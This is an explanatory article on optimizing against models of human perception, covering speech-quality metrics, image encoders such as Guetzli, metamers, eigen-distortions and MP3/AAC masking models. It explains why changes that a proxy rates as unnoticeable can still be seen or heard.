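# When optimizing against models of human perception produces changes people notice

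## What does it mean to optimize against a model of what people notice?

Speech enhancement processes a noisy recording to make the voice clearer. De Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, trained an enhancement model to score as high as possible on PESQ, a standard algorithm that predicts how listeners would rate a recording on a scale from 1 to 5. The model reached 3.82, which would have put it among the best systems on its benchmark, yet ten audio experts rated its output below the noisy recordings it was supposed to improve.

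PESQ is a perceptual proxy, a computational model that stands in for human observers by predicting whether they will notice a change or how good they will find a result. Optimizing against a proxy means searching for an output that serves some goal while the proxy predicts that people will not notice or object. Engineers work this way because they cannot ask people often enough. In one experiment, de Oliveira and colleagues adjusted the samples of a single recorded utterance over 25,000 steps, and each step needed a new score, which no listening panel could have supplied. Under the International Telecommunication Union's standard *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), laboratories should still supplement computed measurements with human ones, because computation alone may not fully characterize a system.

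### The original, the goal, the proxy and the people

Each case has an original, a goal, a proxy and the people who judge the result. In image compression, the original is a photograph. The goal is a small file, and pursuing it makes the output differ from the original because the encoder saves most of its space by discarding detail. The proxy estimates how visible the loss is. The people are whoever looks at the picture afterwards, on screens and at distances the engineer does not control.

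The same parts turn up in fields that otherwise have little in common:

| Field | Original | Goal | What the proxy predicts | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio compression | A recording | A small file | Whether coding noise stays below the masking threshold, the level under which other sound hides it | Listeners |
| Speech enhancement | Clean speech | Removal of noise | The rating listeners would give | Listeners |
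| Attacks on image recognition | A photograph | A machine's misreading | Whether the altered pixels stay invisible | Viewers |
| Text altered to evade a detector | A passage | A wrong verdict from the detector | Whether the meaning survives | Readers |
| Training of AI assistants | Usually none | Answers that people approve of | Which answer people will prefer | Users and reviewers |

The last row differs from the others because a reviewer reading an AI system's answer has no correct original to compare it with. Such a comparison is one of the most sensitive ways to find a fault.

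### Detection is a matter of probability

A listener who is asked fifty times whether a faint hiss is present will give varying answers, even though the hiss stays the same. Researchers therefore describe detection with a psychometric function, which *Psychophysical measurements in children* defines as the relation between stimulus level and the proportion of correct responses. The curve is usually S-shaped, starting at the rate expected from guessing and rising towards 100% as the stimulus level increases. A detection threshold is a point on this curve that researchers choose by convention.

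The usual test is two-option forced choice. A listener hears two intervals, only one of which contains the target, and must say which one, even if they didn't hear the target. Guessing gives 50% correct, so researchers tend to set the threshold at about 75%, midway between chance and a perfect score.

The just-noticeable difference, or JND, comes from the same curve. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues, 2025) defines the JND threshold as the smallest distortion that a random observer detects with a probability of 50%. It also uses the JND as a unit, where a difference of one JND yields 75% correct answers in forced choice. The 50% and 75% figures are consistent, because if half of the observers notice the difference and answer correctly, and the other half guess and are right half of the time, the total is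 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

People can still sometimes detect a change smaller than one JND. The statistical model behind the JND scale treats perceived quality as normally distributed and has no size below which detection stops. In that model, a difference of half a JND gives about 63% correct answers, and a difference of 0.2 JND gives about 55%.

People also differ in what they notice. Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026), in *JPEG AIC2026*, describe the satisfied user ratio, the share of observers who do not perceive a distortion at a given level. At the whole group's threshold, that share is about half. An encoder that placed every picture exactly at one JND would therefore leave damage visible to roughly half its audience, at least under the test conditions.

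Forced choice has a rival, the plain yes/no question, and yes/no answers mix two things together. One is sensitivity, how well the observer can tell a changed item from an unchanged one. The other is the criterion, how much evidence the observer wants before saying yes. Signal detection theory separates them. As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains, an observer always receives noisy evidence, and the criterion shifts with the rewards and penalties for each kind of answer. The sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "d-prime") removes the criterion from the result:

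d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate, the share of changed items the observer says yes to. F is the false alarm rate, the share of unchanged items the observer says yes to. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve.

*The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* contains a toy example whose numbers can also describe a listening test. Suppose a listener hears 25 altered clips and 25 unaltered ones and says "altered" to 20 of the altered clips and 10 of the unaltered ones. Then the hit rate H is 0.8 and the false-alarm rate F is 0.4, the z values are 0.842 and −0.253, and d′ is 1.095. A more cautious listener with the same d′, who says "altered" to only 5% of the unaltered clips, will report only about 29% of the altered ones. A researcher who counted reports would conclude that the second listener usually missed the change, even though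 both listeners hear it equally well.

Both would do the same in a forced-choice test. The share of correct answers is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a d′ of 1.095 gives 78% correct, a little more than one JND. Researchers often set the threshold at a d′ of 1. *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes limit human stereopsis*, a study of depth vision, uses this threshold, which corresponds to 76% correct, close to the 75% that image coders use.

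Each of these numbers depends on how the change is viewed as well as on the change itself. Mohammadi and colleagues list display size, viewing distance, room light and the presence or absence of a reference among the factors that affect a JND, and they conclude that anyone who reports a threshold should also report the conditions. In a flicker test, a standard method, the viewer sees the original next to a picture that alternates between the original and its compressed version, often eight times a second, and has to pick the one that does not flicker. Differences that a viewer might miss in two still pictures can show up as flicker, so a file that is "visually lossless" on a phone may fail this test.

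### Unnoticed alone, unnoticed beside the original, or noticed and not minded

"People did not notice" can describe several different results. The weakest comes from isolated judgment, in which a person sees or hears one item without the original. Television researchers routinely use this method because it is quick. The viewer watches one clip and grades it from "bad" to "excellent".

Viewers who grade a clip without seeing the original can miss some faults. *Research Related to New Audiovisual Quality Recommendation* (2011), a review of methods by the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, a US government laboratory, gives altered colours as an example. Viewers may accept a shifted colour scheme in a clip they see alone, because they expect colours to change with the lighting, but the shift becomes visible beside the original. The review also reports very high correlations between isolated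 and side-by-side methods, so isolated grades do have value. But those comparisons used material with a wide range of quality, and almost any method can separate a good picture from a ruined one. For optimized outputs, the disagreements that matter are over small changes and unusual ones.

Side-by-side judgment is much stricter. The ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015) describes an especially strict test, in which the listener switches between three versions of a sound. Version A is the known original. B and C are the original again and the altered version, in random order, and neither the listener nor the experimenter knows which is which. The listener grades both against A and may repeat the excerpt as often as they like. Switching is nearly instantaneous because memory for sound is unreliable over longer stretches. All the listeners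 are experts, and they train beforehand, preferably on the same material they will grade.

Passing this test is strong evidence in a codec's favour, but a codec that fails may still satisfy nearly everyone who uses it. The ITU does not primarily intend the results to be extrapolated to the general public.

The remaining distinction appears on the same standard's grading scale, where 5.0 means "imperceptible", 4.0 means "perceptible, but not annoying", and the lowest grade, 1.0, means "very annoying". Averages between 4 and 5 are ambiguous. An average of 4.5, for example, could come from listeners who all half-suspect a difference or from a panel in which half are certain of one. An engineer who wants satisfied customers can be content with a 4, but that grade doesn't support a claim that a change is inaudible.

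The scale also can't record improvement, because listeners must count any difference from the original as an impairment. Other methods can, including comparison category rating, which the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences recommended including in a new standard. People rate the second item anywhere from "much worse" to "much better" than the first. This method is better suited to speech enhancement, where listeners are meant to notice the change and like it.

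### What a proxy predicts, and from what

Some proxies predict whether people can detect a change. Butteraugli, a model of human vision from Google, computes a distance between a picture and its altered copy that is meant to track whether a person could tell them apart. Other proxies, such as PESQ and reward models, predict quality or approval. A reward model is trained on human ratings to predict which AI outputs people will prefer, and is then used as a training goal.

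If observers cannot tell an output from its original, they have no basis for liking it less. But a high quality score does not show that they cannot tell the two apart, because people may give full marks to an output they could easily distinguish from the original.

Many image metrics are well regarded because of their results on datasets in which the distortions come in coarse steps. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that such metrics tend to saturate at high quality, where the remaining differences are subtle. Jenadeleh and colleagues ran 36 metrics on 9,618 compressed images in finely spaced steps and found that the metrics disagreed substantially, and more so as the steps got smaller. The metrics therefore cannot all be right, but the experiment cannot show which are, because the researchers spaced the images using another proxy and had no human ratings of them.

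Proxies also differ in what they take as input. A full-reference metric compares the changed signal with its original. A no-reference metric, such as DNSMOS, another predictor of speech quality, uses only the changed signal. Broadcasters also have an intermediate kind for receivers that get only a reduced version of the original for comparison.

A full-reference metric needs the original for comparison, and it can detect any change that its designers thought to measure. A no-reference metric doesn't need an original, so it can score a live call or a newly generated answer. However, it can miss plausible errors, because a wrong word spoken clearly may sound as good as the right one.

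Full-reference metrics do not always predict side-by-side judgments, nor do no-reference metrics always predict isolated ones. For example, PESQ uses the clean recording in its computation but predicts a mean opinion score, the average grade that listeners typically give to a recording heard by itself.

### A limit, a penalty or the goal itself

An error in the proxy can do more or less harm depending on how the engineer uses the proxy. In what follows, x is the original, y is the output, G(y) is the quantity the engineer wants to reduce, such as file size, and D(x, y) is the difference that the proxy predicts people will perceive.

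With a hard limit, the optimizer reduces G(y) subject to D(x, y) ≤ τ, where τ is the largest difference allowed. Guetzli, an image encoder that Alakuijala, Obryk and colleagues (2017) built around Butteraugli, works this way. A JPEG file stores each small block of a picture as a set of coefficients, and zeros take up almost no space. Guetzli first coarsens the whole image until the predicted distance is at most 97% of the limit. It then sets the least important coefficients in each block to zero, measures the distance again, and adjusts the number of zeros until the result is just under the limit everywhere. Because Guetzli uses the whole allowance by design, damage to its finished pictures would be visible if the proxy were even slightly too lenient.

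With a penalty, the optimizer reduces G(y) + λD(x, y), where the weight λ sets how much D counts relative to G. The penalty doesn't forbid any difference, so the optimizer will make a visible change if it lowers G by more than it raises λD. The size of λ is hard to interpret because G and D have different units. In *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026) studied a speech model with a PESQ term at weights of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001. The average PESQ score on the standard test set rose from 2.91 without the term to 3.73 at the highest weight, even though that weight looks negligible.

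The proxy can also be the whole training objective, as it was for the model that scored 3.82. The objective then has no other term to penalize an output that scores well but sounds bad.

This risk is commonly called Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar general form in 1997, when writing about the auditing of British universities: once people aim at a measure, it stops measuring well. For a perceptual proxy, the regularity is its agreement with human judgments on the signals its designers tested, but optimization can produce signals unlike any of those.

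Optimizing against a proxy does not always backfire. In *Users prefer Guetzli JPEG over same-sized libjpeg*, Alakuijala, Obryk and colleagues (2017) had people compare Guetzli's pictures with those of a standard encoder at equal file size, and 75% of the ratings favoured Guetzli. Butteraugli had guided Guetzli towards pictures that people liked better. But a preference between two compressed versions does not show whether people could tell Guetzli's pictures from the originals.

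## Why can a change pass the model and still be noticed?

Two beams of light can contain different mixtures of wavelengths and still look the same colour. The eye has three types of cone, so it reduces every mixture to three numbers, and people cannot distinguish two mixtures that share all three. Physically different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart are called metamers. Models have metamers too, because a perceptual proxy reduces a picture or a sound to a set of internal values. When two inputs produce the same values, the proxy gives both the same output, however different they look or sound to a person.

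Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026), in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, draw a map on which every point is an image. The map is divided into tiles of human metamers, which are images that look the same to people. The model's metamers of an original image form an ellipse around it. If the ellipse lies inside the original's tile, people won't notice any change that passes the model. Where the ellipse extends beyond the tile, the model accepts images that people can tell from the original. Where the tile extends beyond the ellipse, the engineer only loses some efficiency, because the model rejects changes that nobody would notice.

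An optimizer tends to find changes that people notice but the perceptual model misses. Only changes the model detects count toward the limit, so the optimizer makes as many undetected changes as will improve its objective.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a picture can change in only two ways, in brightness by an amount b and in colour by an amount c. People weigh both equally, and the model gives colour almost no weight. As matrices, the human weights are H = diag(1, 1) and the model's are M = diag(1, 0.01). For a change δ = (b, c), the distances are √(δᵀHδ) and √(δᵀMδ), which come to:

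human distance = √(b² + c²)

model distance = √(b² + 0.01c²)

Let a human distance of 1 be the detection threshold. The engineer allows a model distance of up to 1, believing the two scales match. Both kinds of change contribute equally to the goal, so the gain is b + c, or gᵀδ with g = (1, 1).

An unoptimized change with b = c has a model distance of √1.01 × b, which reaches the limit at b = 0.995. The human distance is then √2 × 0.995, or about 1.41, so the model is somewhat too lenient.

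The optimizer maximizes the gain at a fixed model distance. At the maximum, small increases in the brightness and colour changes must give the same gain per unit of added squared model distance. Otherwise, trading some of one change for the other would increase the gain at the same distance. This condition gives g = kMδ for some constant k, so δ is proportional to M⁻¹g, which is (1, 100). A change of (1, 100) has a model distance of √(1 + 0.01 × 100²) = √101, or about 10.05, so dividing the change by √101 brings it exactly to the limit.

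| Change | Brightness b | Colour c | Model distance | Human distance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in both | 0.995 | 0.995 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.99 |
| Optimized | 0.0995 | 9.95 | 1 | 9.95 | 10.05 |

Both changes have the same proxy score, but the optimized one is about ten times the human threshold. Visibility was not part of the optimization objective, yet the resulting change is nearly as visible as this limit allows. The maximum would be a pure colour change, with a human distance of 10.

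Tightening the limit to 0.1 keeps the optimized change just below the human threshold, but reduces the gain to about 1.0. An accurate model would have allowed a gain of 1.41 without crossing the threshold, so guarding against the model's error sacrifices almost 30% of the benefit. The model's error about colour would do no harm if only brightness changes served the goal, because the optimizer would then leave colour alone.

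For real models, weights of this kind come from the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a system's responses reveal about a small change in its input. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's sensitivity to a small distortion ε as √(εᵀIε), where I is that matrix. For a model without randomness of its own, the paper assumes that equal Gaussian noise affects every response. The matrix is then JᵀJ, where J lists how much each response changes with each pixel, and the sensitivity is the distance that the model's responses move.

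Given two such matrices, I_A and I_B, one can calculate which distortions two systems disagree about most. Zhou and colleagues (2023) solve I_A ε = λ I_B ε and pick the distortions ε with the largest and smallest λ. For H and M above, the values of λ are 1 and 100, and the square root of 100 is the tenfold error in colour. But nobody can determine H for a person looking at a real photograph, because that would take threshold measurements in about as many directions as the photograph has pixels. The quadratic form is also only an approximation for small changes. Experimenters therefore use the model to generate stimuli and ask people whether they can see the difference.

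### What people see in a model's metamers

Vision is coarser away from the centre of gaze. One family of models accounts for this by averaging visual features over regions that grow with distance from the centre. The scale is the ratio of a region's diameter to that distance, so at a scale of 0.5, a region 10 degrees out is 5 degrees wide. A program synthesizes a metamer by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until the averaged features match those of a photograph. Larger regions leave more room for the synthesized picture to differ from the photograph. The critical scale is the largest scale at which people still cannot tell the pictures apart.

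In 2011 Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli used a model of texture features to estimate a critical scale of about 0.5, which matches the rate at which receptive fields grow in V2, an early area of the visual cortex. Their observers compared synthesized pictures only with each other, never with the original scenes, as Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019) point out in *Image content is more important than Bouma’s Law for scene metamers*. Later writers nevertheless took the result as evidence that the synthesized pictures look like natural scenes. Two patches of white noise with the same average brightness and contrast as a photograph would easily pass the same test, because people can hardly tell one patch from the other, even though they would easily tell either patch from the photograph.

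Wallis and colleagues added the original photographs to the comparison. Eight observers, including two of the researchers, saw three pictures in succession, two of them identical, and had to pick the odd one out, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Ten of the 20 photographs were "scene-like", with faces, text, buildings or long edges, and ten were "texture-like", with material such as grass, gravel or fur. At a scale near 0.5, every observer scored well above chance in telling originals from synthesized pictures. The critical scale was about 0.22 for scene-like pictures and 0.36 for texture-like ones. The lower figure is an extrapolation, because observers could still distinguish the scene-like pictures from their originals at 0.25, the smallest scale the researchers could produce.

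The missing originals do not explain the whole drop from 0.5. When the same observers compared synthesized pictures with each other, the estimates were 0.28 and 0.37, still well below 0.5, though with wide margins of error. Broderick and colleagues show the effect of the comparison more clearly, using two simpler models. One averages luminance, roughly the brightness of each region. The other also averages spectral energy, the strength of patterns at four orientations and six sizes. Eight observers saw a picture for a fifth of a second, then a grey screen, then the picture again with its left or right half changed, and reported which half had changed.

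| Study and model | Comparison | Starting image | Critical scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallis, texture, scene-like pictures | Original and synthesized | Noise | 0.22 |
| Wallis, texture, scene-like pictures | Two synthesized | Noise | 0.28 |
| Wallis, texture, texture-like pictures | Original and synthesized | Noise | 0.36 |
| Wallis, texture, texture-like pictures | Two synthesized | Noise | 0.37 |
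| Broderick, energy | Original and synthesized | Noise | 0.065 |
| Broderick, energy | Original and synthesized | Another photograph | 0.068 |
| Broderick, energy | Two synthesized | Another photograph | 0.114 |
| Broderick, energy | Two synthesized | Noise | 0.252 |
| Broderick, luminance | Original and synthesized | Noise | 0.017 |
| Broderick, luminance | Two synthesized | Noise | None found |

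For the energy model, the critical scale is about a quarter as large when observers compare a synthesized picture with the original as when they compare two synthesized pictures. The luminance model is the extreme case. Its synthesized pictures look like noise at large scales, and the one observer who tried could barely tell two of them apart at any scale, though anyone could tell either from the photograph. An engineer who compared this model's outputs only with each other would miss how different they look from the photograph.

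The starting image matters because a synthesis program reaches only some of the pictures that the model cannot distinguish. Programs that start from noise reach pictures that resemble one another. When Broderick and colleagues started from a different photograph, remnants of it survived in the result, such as traces of power lines in a corner, and these made two synthesized pictures easier to tell apart. The starting image made almost no difference when a synthesized picture was compared with the original. The results for photographic starts come from a single observer, one of the authors, so the exact values are uncertain. Still, an optimizer also has a starting point and a goal, so a clean result from one search is weak evidence about the pictures that a different search would reach.

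Deza, Jonnalagadda and Eckstein's *Towards Metamerism via Foveated Style Transfer* (2017) also found that the critical scale depends on which pictures people compare. It used a much faster method, a neural network that synthesizes a picture in about a second. The critical scale matched V2 when people compared two synthesized pictures, but it matched V1, an earlier visual area with smaller receptive fields, when they compared a synthesized picture with a reference image.

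People can miss far larger changes when they have to compare a scene with their memory of it. In *Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding* by Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026), 45 people looked at a scene, waited five seconds, and then saw either the same scene or a generated one for a fifth of a second. The researchers counted a generated scene as a metamer whenever a participant called it the same, and many scenes met this standard. It is a much weaker standard than in a test that shows a picture and its original only moments apart.

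The studies differ on how much the content of a picture matters. Wallis and colleagues found a lower critical scale for scenes than for textures. In a second experiment, they replaced a round patch of a photograph with synthetic texture. Observers stayed near chance when the patch covered texture, even at a radius of almost five degrees, but readily detected large patches over scene-like regions. Broderick and colleagues found that the critical scale hardly varied from picture to picture, although content strongly affected how visible the changes became beyond it. With the energy model, observers never got above 60% correct for a photograph of a llama, while changes were easiest to detect in a New York skyline full of sharp edges. The two studies used different models, and a model's errors will be most visible in pictures with many of the features it leaves out. Passing a test on one kind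 of picture therefore doesn't show that a model will pass on another.

### Why good correlations give little protection

Developers usually judge a proxy by how well its scores correlate with human ratings of distorted pictures. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) showed how little this correlation can reveal in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*. They trained several models on the same public database of rated distortions. On pictures held back from training, a generic neural network with 436,908 parameters reached a correlation of 0.86 with human ratings. A model that reweighted the layers of VGG16, a network built to recognize objects, reached 0.84. A model that imitated the early visual pathway between the eye and the cortex reached 0.82 with only 12 parameters.

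The researchers then took six photographs and computed, for each model, the changes it predicted would be most and least noticeable. These are the eigenvectors of the model's Fisher information matrix with the largest and smallest eigenvalues, so they are called eigen-distortions. Nineteen observers saw the original and the altered photograph in random order and chose the more distorted one. The researchers varied the strength of the change to find the level at which 75% of answers were correct. If a model is right, its "least noticeable" change should have to be much stronger than its "most noticeable" one for people to detect it.

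The 12-parameter model predicted human sensitivity far better than either network. A simplified version of it also beat both networks, even though its correlation with the ratings was only 0.74. Choosing a proxy by that correlation would have ranked these models in nearly the reverse order. The test covers only six photographs and two extreme directions for each, but the direction predicted to be least noticeable is important because an optimizer can make the largest change there within a given limit on predicted visibility.

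Part of the explanation is that ordinary distortions rarely point in a direction the model underweights. The worked example can be extended to 1,000 dimensions, all equally visible to people, with a model that weights 999 of them correctly and gives the last a weight of 0.01. For a change spread equally over all the dimensions, the human and model distances agree to within 0.05%, so a database of random distortions would almost never expose the error. But if the goal gains equally from every dimension, an optimizer immediately finds a change whose human distance is 3.2 times its model distance.

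Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues saw the same thing with real models. They took four versions of the early-vision model and computed the pair of distortions on which the versions disagreed most. The versions differed widely in their relative sensitivity to that pair, but hardly at all for random distortions. The researchers then rescaled the pair so that one version rated both distortions equally noticeable. One was obvious and the other invisible. (This was the researchers' own inspection of the pictures, without measured thresholds.)

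A proxy can also achieve a high correlation by tracking the strength of a distortion, which is relatively easy. If every distortion in a database changed brightness and colour equally, the faulty model in the two-dimensional example would always give 0.71 times the human distance. It would correlate perfectly with human judgements, so testing it on that database would not reveal that it nearly ignores colour.

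Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) used their *MAME* method to measure how strong a change must be for people to notice it. Eight people compared photographs with altered versions, shown away from the centre of gaze, and the program used their answers to strengthen or weaken each kind of change until it was just detectable. Some changes altered features from the first layer of a recognition network, and others altered features from its later layers. At the human threshold, all should count as equally visible, but three common quality metrics, SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS, scored the first-layer changes as considerably larger. A single limit on such a score, if loose enough to allow every undetectable first-layer change, would also allow later-layer changes that people can see.

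### Noise that a network recognizes as a photograph

Recognition networks show most clearly how different a model's metamers can look or sound to people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from white noise and adjusted it until the activity it produced at a chosen stage of a network matched the activity produced by a real photograph or spoken word. They then asked people to sort the pictures into 16 categories or identify the word from 793 options.

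When the pictures and sounds were matched to the originals at an early stage of the network, they closely resembled the originals and people recognized them. When the match was at a late stage, people recognized them at or near chance and many seemed to be noise, though the networks still classified them correctly. Four of the first five vision networks tested ranked among the eleven best at predicting activity in the visual cortex at the time, so predicting brain activity well gave no more protection against this failure than predicting ratings well.

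Adversarial training, in which a network learns from examples altered to fool it, made the metamers easier for people to recognize, but those from the late stages were still harder to recognize than natural pictures and sounds. Other networks usually could not recognize a standard network's late-stage metamers either, which suggests that many of a network's blind spots are specific to that network. A second, different model might therefore detect some of the changes that the first misses.

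Engineers build proxies for human perception from these networks, although the networks learned to recognize things, not to predict what people notice. LPIPS, for instance, compares two pictures by the activity they cause inside a recognition network. A proxy that compares early stages of the network as well as late ones gives an optimizer less freedom, because matching an early stage keeps the picture close to the original. A proxy that compares only late stages could give a near-perfect score to an image that looks like static.

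### Four separate causes

There are several possible reasons why people notice a change that was supposed to be imperceptible, and each needs a different fix.

The model may omit a feature that people use. The energy model records how strong the patterns in a region are but not exactly where they lie, so it does not fix the position of a sharp edge. Wallis and colleagues suspect that texture models lose the junctions where edges meet. Photographs with more T-shaped junctions tended to need smaller regions for changes to go unnoticed (r = −0.54). However, the researchers formed this idea after seeing the data and had only 20 photographs.

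The metrics that engineers use every day often leave out parts of human vision. In *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested 34 of them on the simple striped patterns of classic vision experiments. People detect faint stripes best at 2 to 4 cycles per degree of visual angle, but PSNR, which measures pixel error, responds equally to stripes of every width, and SSIM responds most to the finest. On a score of agreement with human contrast detection, where 1 would be perfect, SSIM got 0.06 and its multi-scale version 0.68. ColorVideoVDP scored highest, at 0.89, partly because its designers built it on the same model of human sensitivity that the test used as its reference. It scored only 0.57 on a test of masking, in which the pattern had to be detected against noise. One version of LPIPS scored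 0.90 on that test but 0.29 on plain detection.

A model can also be accurate for the conditions in which its data were collected and wrong for those in which people see the result. The best metamers of Broderick and colleagues look identical to the original only while the viewer stares at the centre, and a glance to the side reveals the distortion. Viewing distance matters too, but most of the metrics that Hammou and colleagues tested ignore it. On a screen viewed at 60 pixels per degree, stripes that repeat every 10 pixels have 6 cycles per degree. From half the distance they have 3, where human vision is most sensitive, yet such a metric gives the same score. Thresholds measured on one kind of distortion, such as faint stripes against a grey background, also need not hold for another, such as a smear across a face.

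A change can also pass the model because the designers chose the right features but implemented them badly. Many recognition networks shrink their internal images without first filtering out fine detail, which violates the sampling theorem and turns fine patterns into false coarse ones. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested a network with the filtering added, and people found the metamers from its middle stages much easier to recognize. Those from its final stages barely improved, so the missing filtering was only part of the problem.

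The last cause is using a penalty instead of a hard limit, which can produce noticeable changes even when the model is accurate. Suppose the model weighs brightness and colour exactly as people do, and the optimizer maximizes b + c − λ(b² + c²). The best choice is b = c = 1/(2λ). With λ = 0.1, both changes equal 5, and the human distance and the model's distance are both 7.1, far above the threshold.

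An engineer can often tell these causes apart. If the proxy's score for the finished output is poor, the goal has outweighed the penalty, and a larger λ or a hard limit should help. If the score is good and the change disappears once the viewer returns to the assumed distance and point of gaze, the viewing conditions were the cause. A change that stays visible under those conditions points to a missing feature, a bug, or thresholds taken from another kind of distortion. Simple patterns with known human thresholds, like those of Hammou and colleagues, can then help narrow down the cause.

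## When do listeners hear what a codec's hearing model calls inaudible?

An audio codec is a pair of programs, an encoder that shrinks a recording and a decoder that turns the small file back into sound. MP3 and its successor AAC save much of their space by rounding, which stores the sound less precisely. Engineers call the rounding error quantization noise. The encoder uses a hearing model to put that noise where the music will mask it.

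How noise is spread across frequencies can matter more than how much of it there is. Bosi (2015) describes a 1991 demonstration by James Johnston and Karlheinz Brandenburg, two engineers who helped develop these codecs. They added noise to a recording at 13 decibels (dB) below the music, or about a twentieth of its power. In one version the noise was equally strong at all frequencies, and in the other it stayed under the masking threshold. The two versions had the same signal-to-noise ratio but very different perceived quality, and the demonstration became known as the "13 dB miracle".

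### How an encoder computes a masking threshold

*Transform Coding of Audio Signals Using Perceptual Noise Criteria* (Johnston, 1988) describes an early way to calculate masking thresholds, the levels below which noise is predicted to be inaudible. Researchers later used similar thresholds to hide attacks on speech recognizers. Johnston's coder takes 64 milliseconds of sound at a time and computes the power at each frequency. It then adds up the power in each critical band, a range of frequencies within which sounds mask one another most strongly. The bands widen from 100 Hz in the bass to 3,500 Hz at the top of the coder's range.

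A loud sound also masks sounds in neighbouring bands, so the model next spreads each band's power over the others. Masking reaches further up in frequency than down. The review *Psychoacoustic Models for Perceptual Audio Coding* describes a simplified model in which masking weakens by 15 dB per band above the masker and 30 dB per band below.

The model must also classify the masker, because noise hides a tone far better than a tone hides noise. Johnston used spectral flatness, the geometric mean of the power spectrum divided by its arithmetic mean. Flatness is 0 dB for an even, noise-like spectrum and drops far below that when a few frequencies hold most of the power. He converted it to a tonality value α, which rises from 0 at a flatness of 0 dB to 1 at −60 dB or lower. The threshold in band number i lies below the band's spread power by

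offset = α(14.5 + i) + (1 − α) × 5.5 dB

The model corrects for the power that spreading adds, compares the result with the threshold in quiet (the faintest sound that people can hear in silence), and keeps whichever is higher. This comparison requires a guess about playback volume. Johnston assumed that a 4 kHz signal with a peak of one step on the 16-bit scale would be just audible, but a listener can turn the music up. Brandenburg, Faller and colleagues (2013) explain in *Perceptual Coding of High-Quality Digital Audio* that commercial encoders therefore set this threshold very low.

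The table gives the noise that the formula allows for a 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz, which falls in band 9, if the model classifies the tone correctly, halfway or not at all. This example ignores the other bands.

| Model treats the sound as | α | Offset | Noise allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pure tone | 1 | 14.5 + 9 = 23.5 dB | 36.5 dB |
| Half tone, half noise | 0.5 | 14.5 dB | 45.5 dB |
| Noise | 0 | 5.5 dB | 54.5 dB |

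Treating the tone as noise allows 18 dB too much noise, or 63 times the power. Each extra bit per stored value lowers quantization noise by about 6 dB, so the mistake would save about three bits on every value in the band. An encoder designed to minimize file size would therefore add the full 18 dB of extra noise.

Mistakes of this kind are easy to make with real music. Johnston's formula uses a single α for the whole spectrum, so a flute playing over hissing cymbals gets a compromise value that allows too much noise around the flute's notes. The model that MP3 encoders usually follow computes tonality separately for each band, based on how well earlier blocks predict the current one, because steady tones are more predictable than noise.

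The offsets are also uncertain. Brandenburg and colleagues give about 30 dB as the usual offset for a tone masking noise, which would allow only 30 dB of noise in the example, 6.5 dB less than Johnston's formula allows. The review gives about 20 dB for the same effect. It also describes fast encoders that avoid the problem by starting with an offset of 29 dB for every sound, tonal or not, and then relaxing the threshold as far as the available bits require.

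### When the bits run out

Guetzli, the image encoder described earlier, fixes the predicted visibility and makes the file as small as it can. A codec with a constant bit rate instead fixes the number of bits and lets the amount of audible noise vary.

*MP3 and AAC explained* (Brandenburg, 1999) describes the two nested loops an MP3 encoder usually uses to decide how coarsely to round the music. The inner loop makes the rounding coarser until a block of music fits into the bits available. The outer loop then compares the rounding noise in each band with the masking threshold, and makes the rounding finer in any band where the noise is too strong. Finer rounding uses more bits, so the inner loop has to run again. The process ends when the noise is below the threshold in every band.

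For difficult music at a low bit rate, an encoder may never find a setting that both fits the bit limit and keeps the noise below the level its hearing model predicts people will hear. The outer loop keeps making the rounding finer to reduce noise, and the inner loop keeps making it coarser to save bits, so encoders need a rule for when to stop. The finished file then contains noise that the model predicts people will hear. An engineer can find this failure without a listening test by checking the encoder's figures.

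Brandenburg recommends adjusting the model for each bit rate so that the loops normally finish, even if this causes audible differences, because the result still sounds better than when a strict model keeps the loops from finishing.

An encoder that runs short of bits may also delete some frequencies, most often the high ones. Listeners object more when the cutoff changes from block to block, about every 24 milliseconds, than when it stays constant. Brandenburg therefore prefers a fixed cutoff at 16 kHz, or lower if necessary. Many young people can hear single tones at 20 kHz, but he knew of no experiment that proved beyond doubt that anyone could hear the difference when everything above 16 kHz was removed from music. At 64 kbit/s for stereo, where the cutoff has to be lower, even trained listeners sometimes disagreed completely about where to put it.

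### Noise that arrives before the sound that should mask it

Listeners can hear a different fault in recordings of castanets, even when the noise in every band is below the calculated threshold. The encoder works on the spectrum of a whole block, so any error spreads across the block when the decoder turns the spectrum back into sound. Herre and Johnston (1996), in *Enhancing the Performance of Perceptual Audio Coders by Using Temporal Noise Shaping*, put this spread at more than 40 milliseconds for common designs. If a block contains 30 milliseconds of silence and then a loud click, the click raises the threshold for the block, so the encoder rounds the spectrum more coarsely and part of the resulting noise falls in the silence.

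A loud sound masks noise for 10 to 50 milliseconds after it, but only for about 0.5 to 2 milliseconds before it. In this example, about 28 milliseconds of noise would be unmasked, and listeners may hear a short burst before the click, called a pre-echo. The spectrum-based threshold doesn't predict the pre-echo because it has one value per band for the whole block, while the masking changes within the block.

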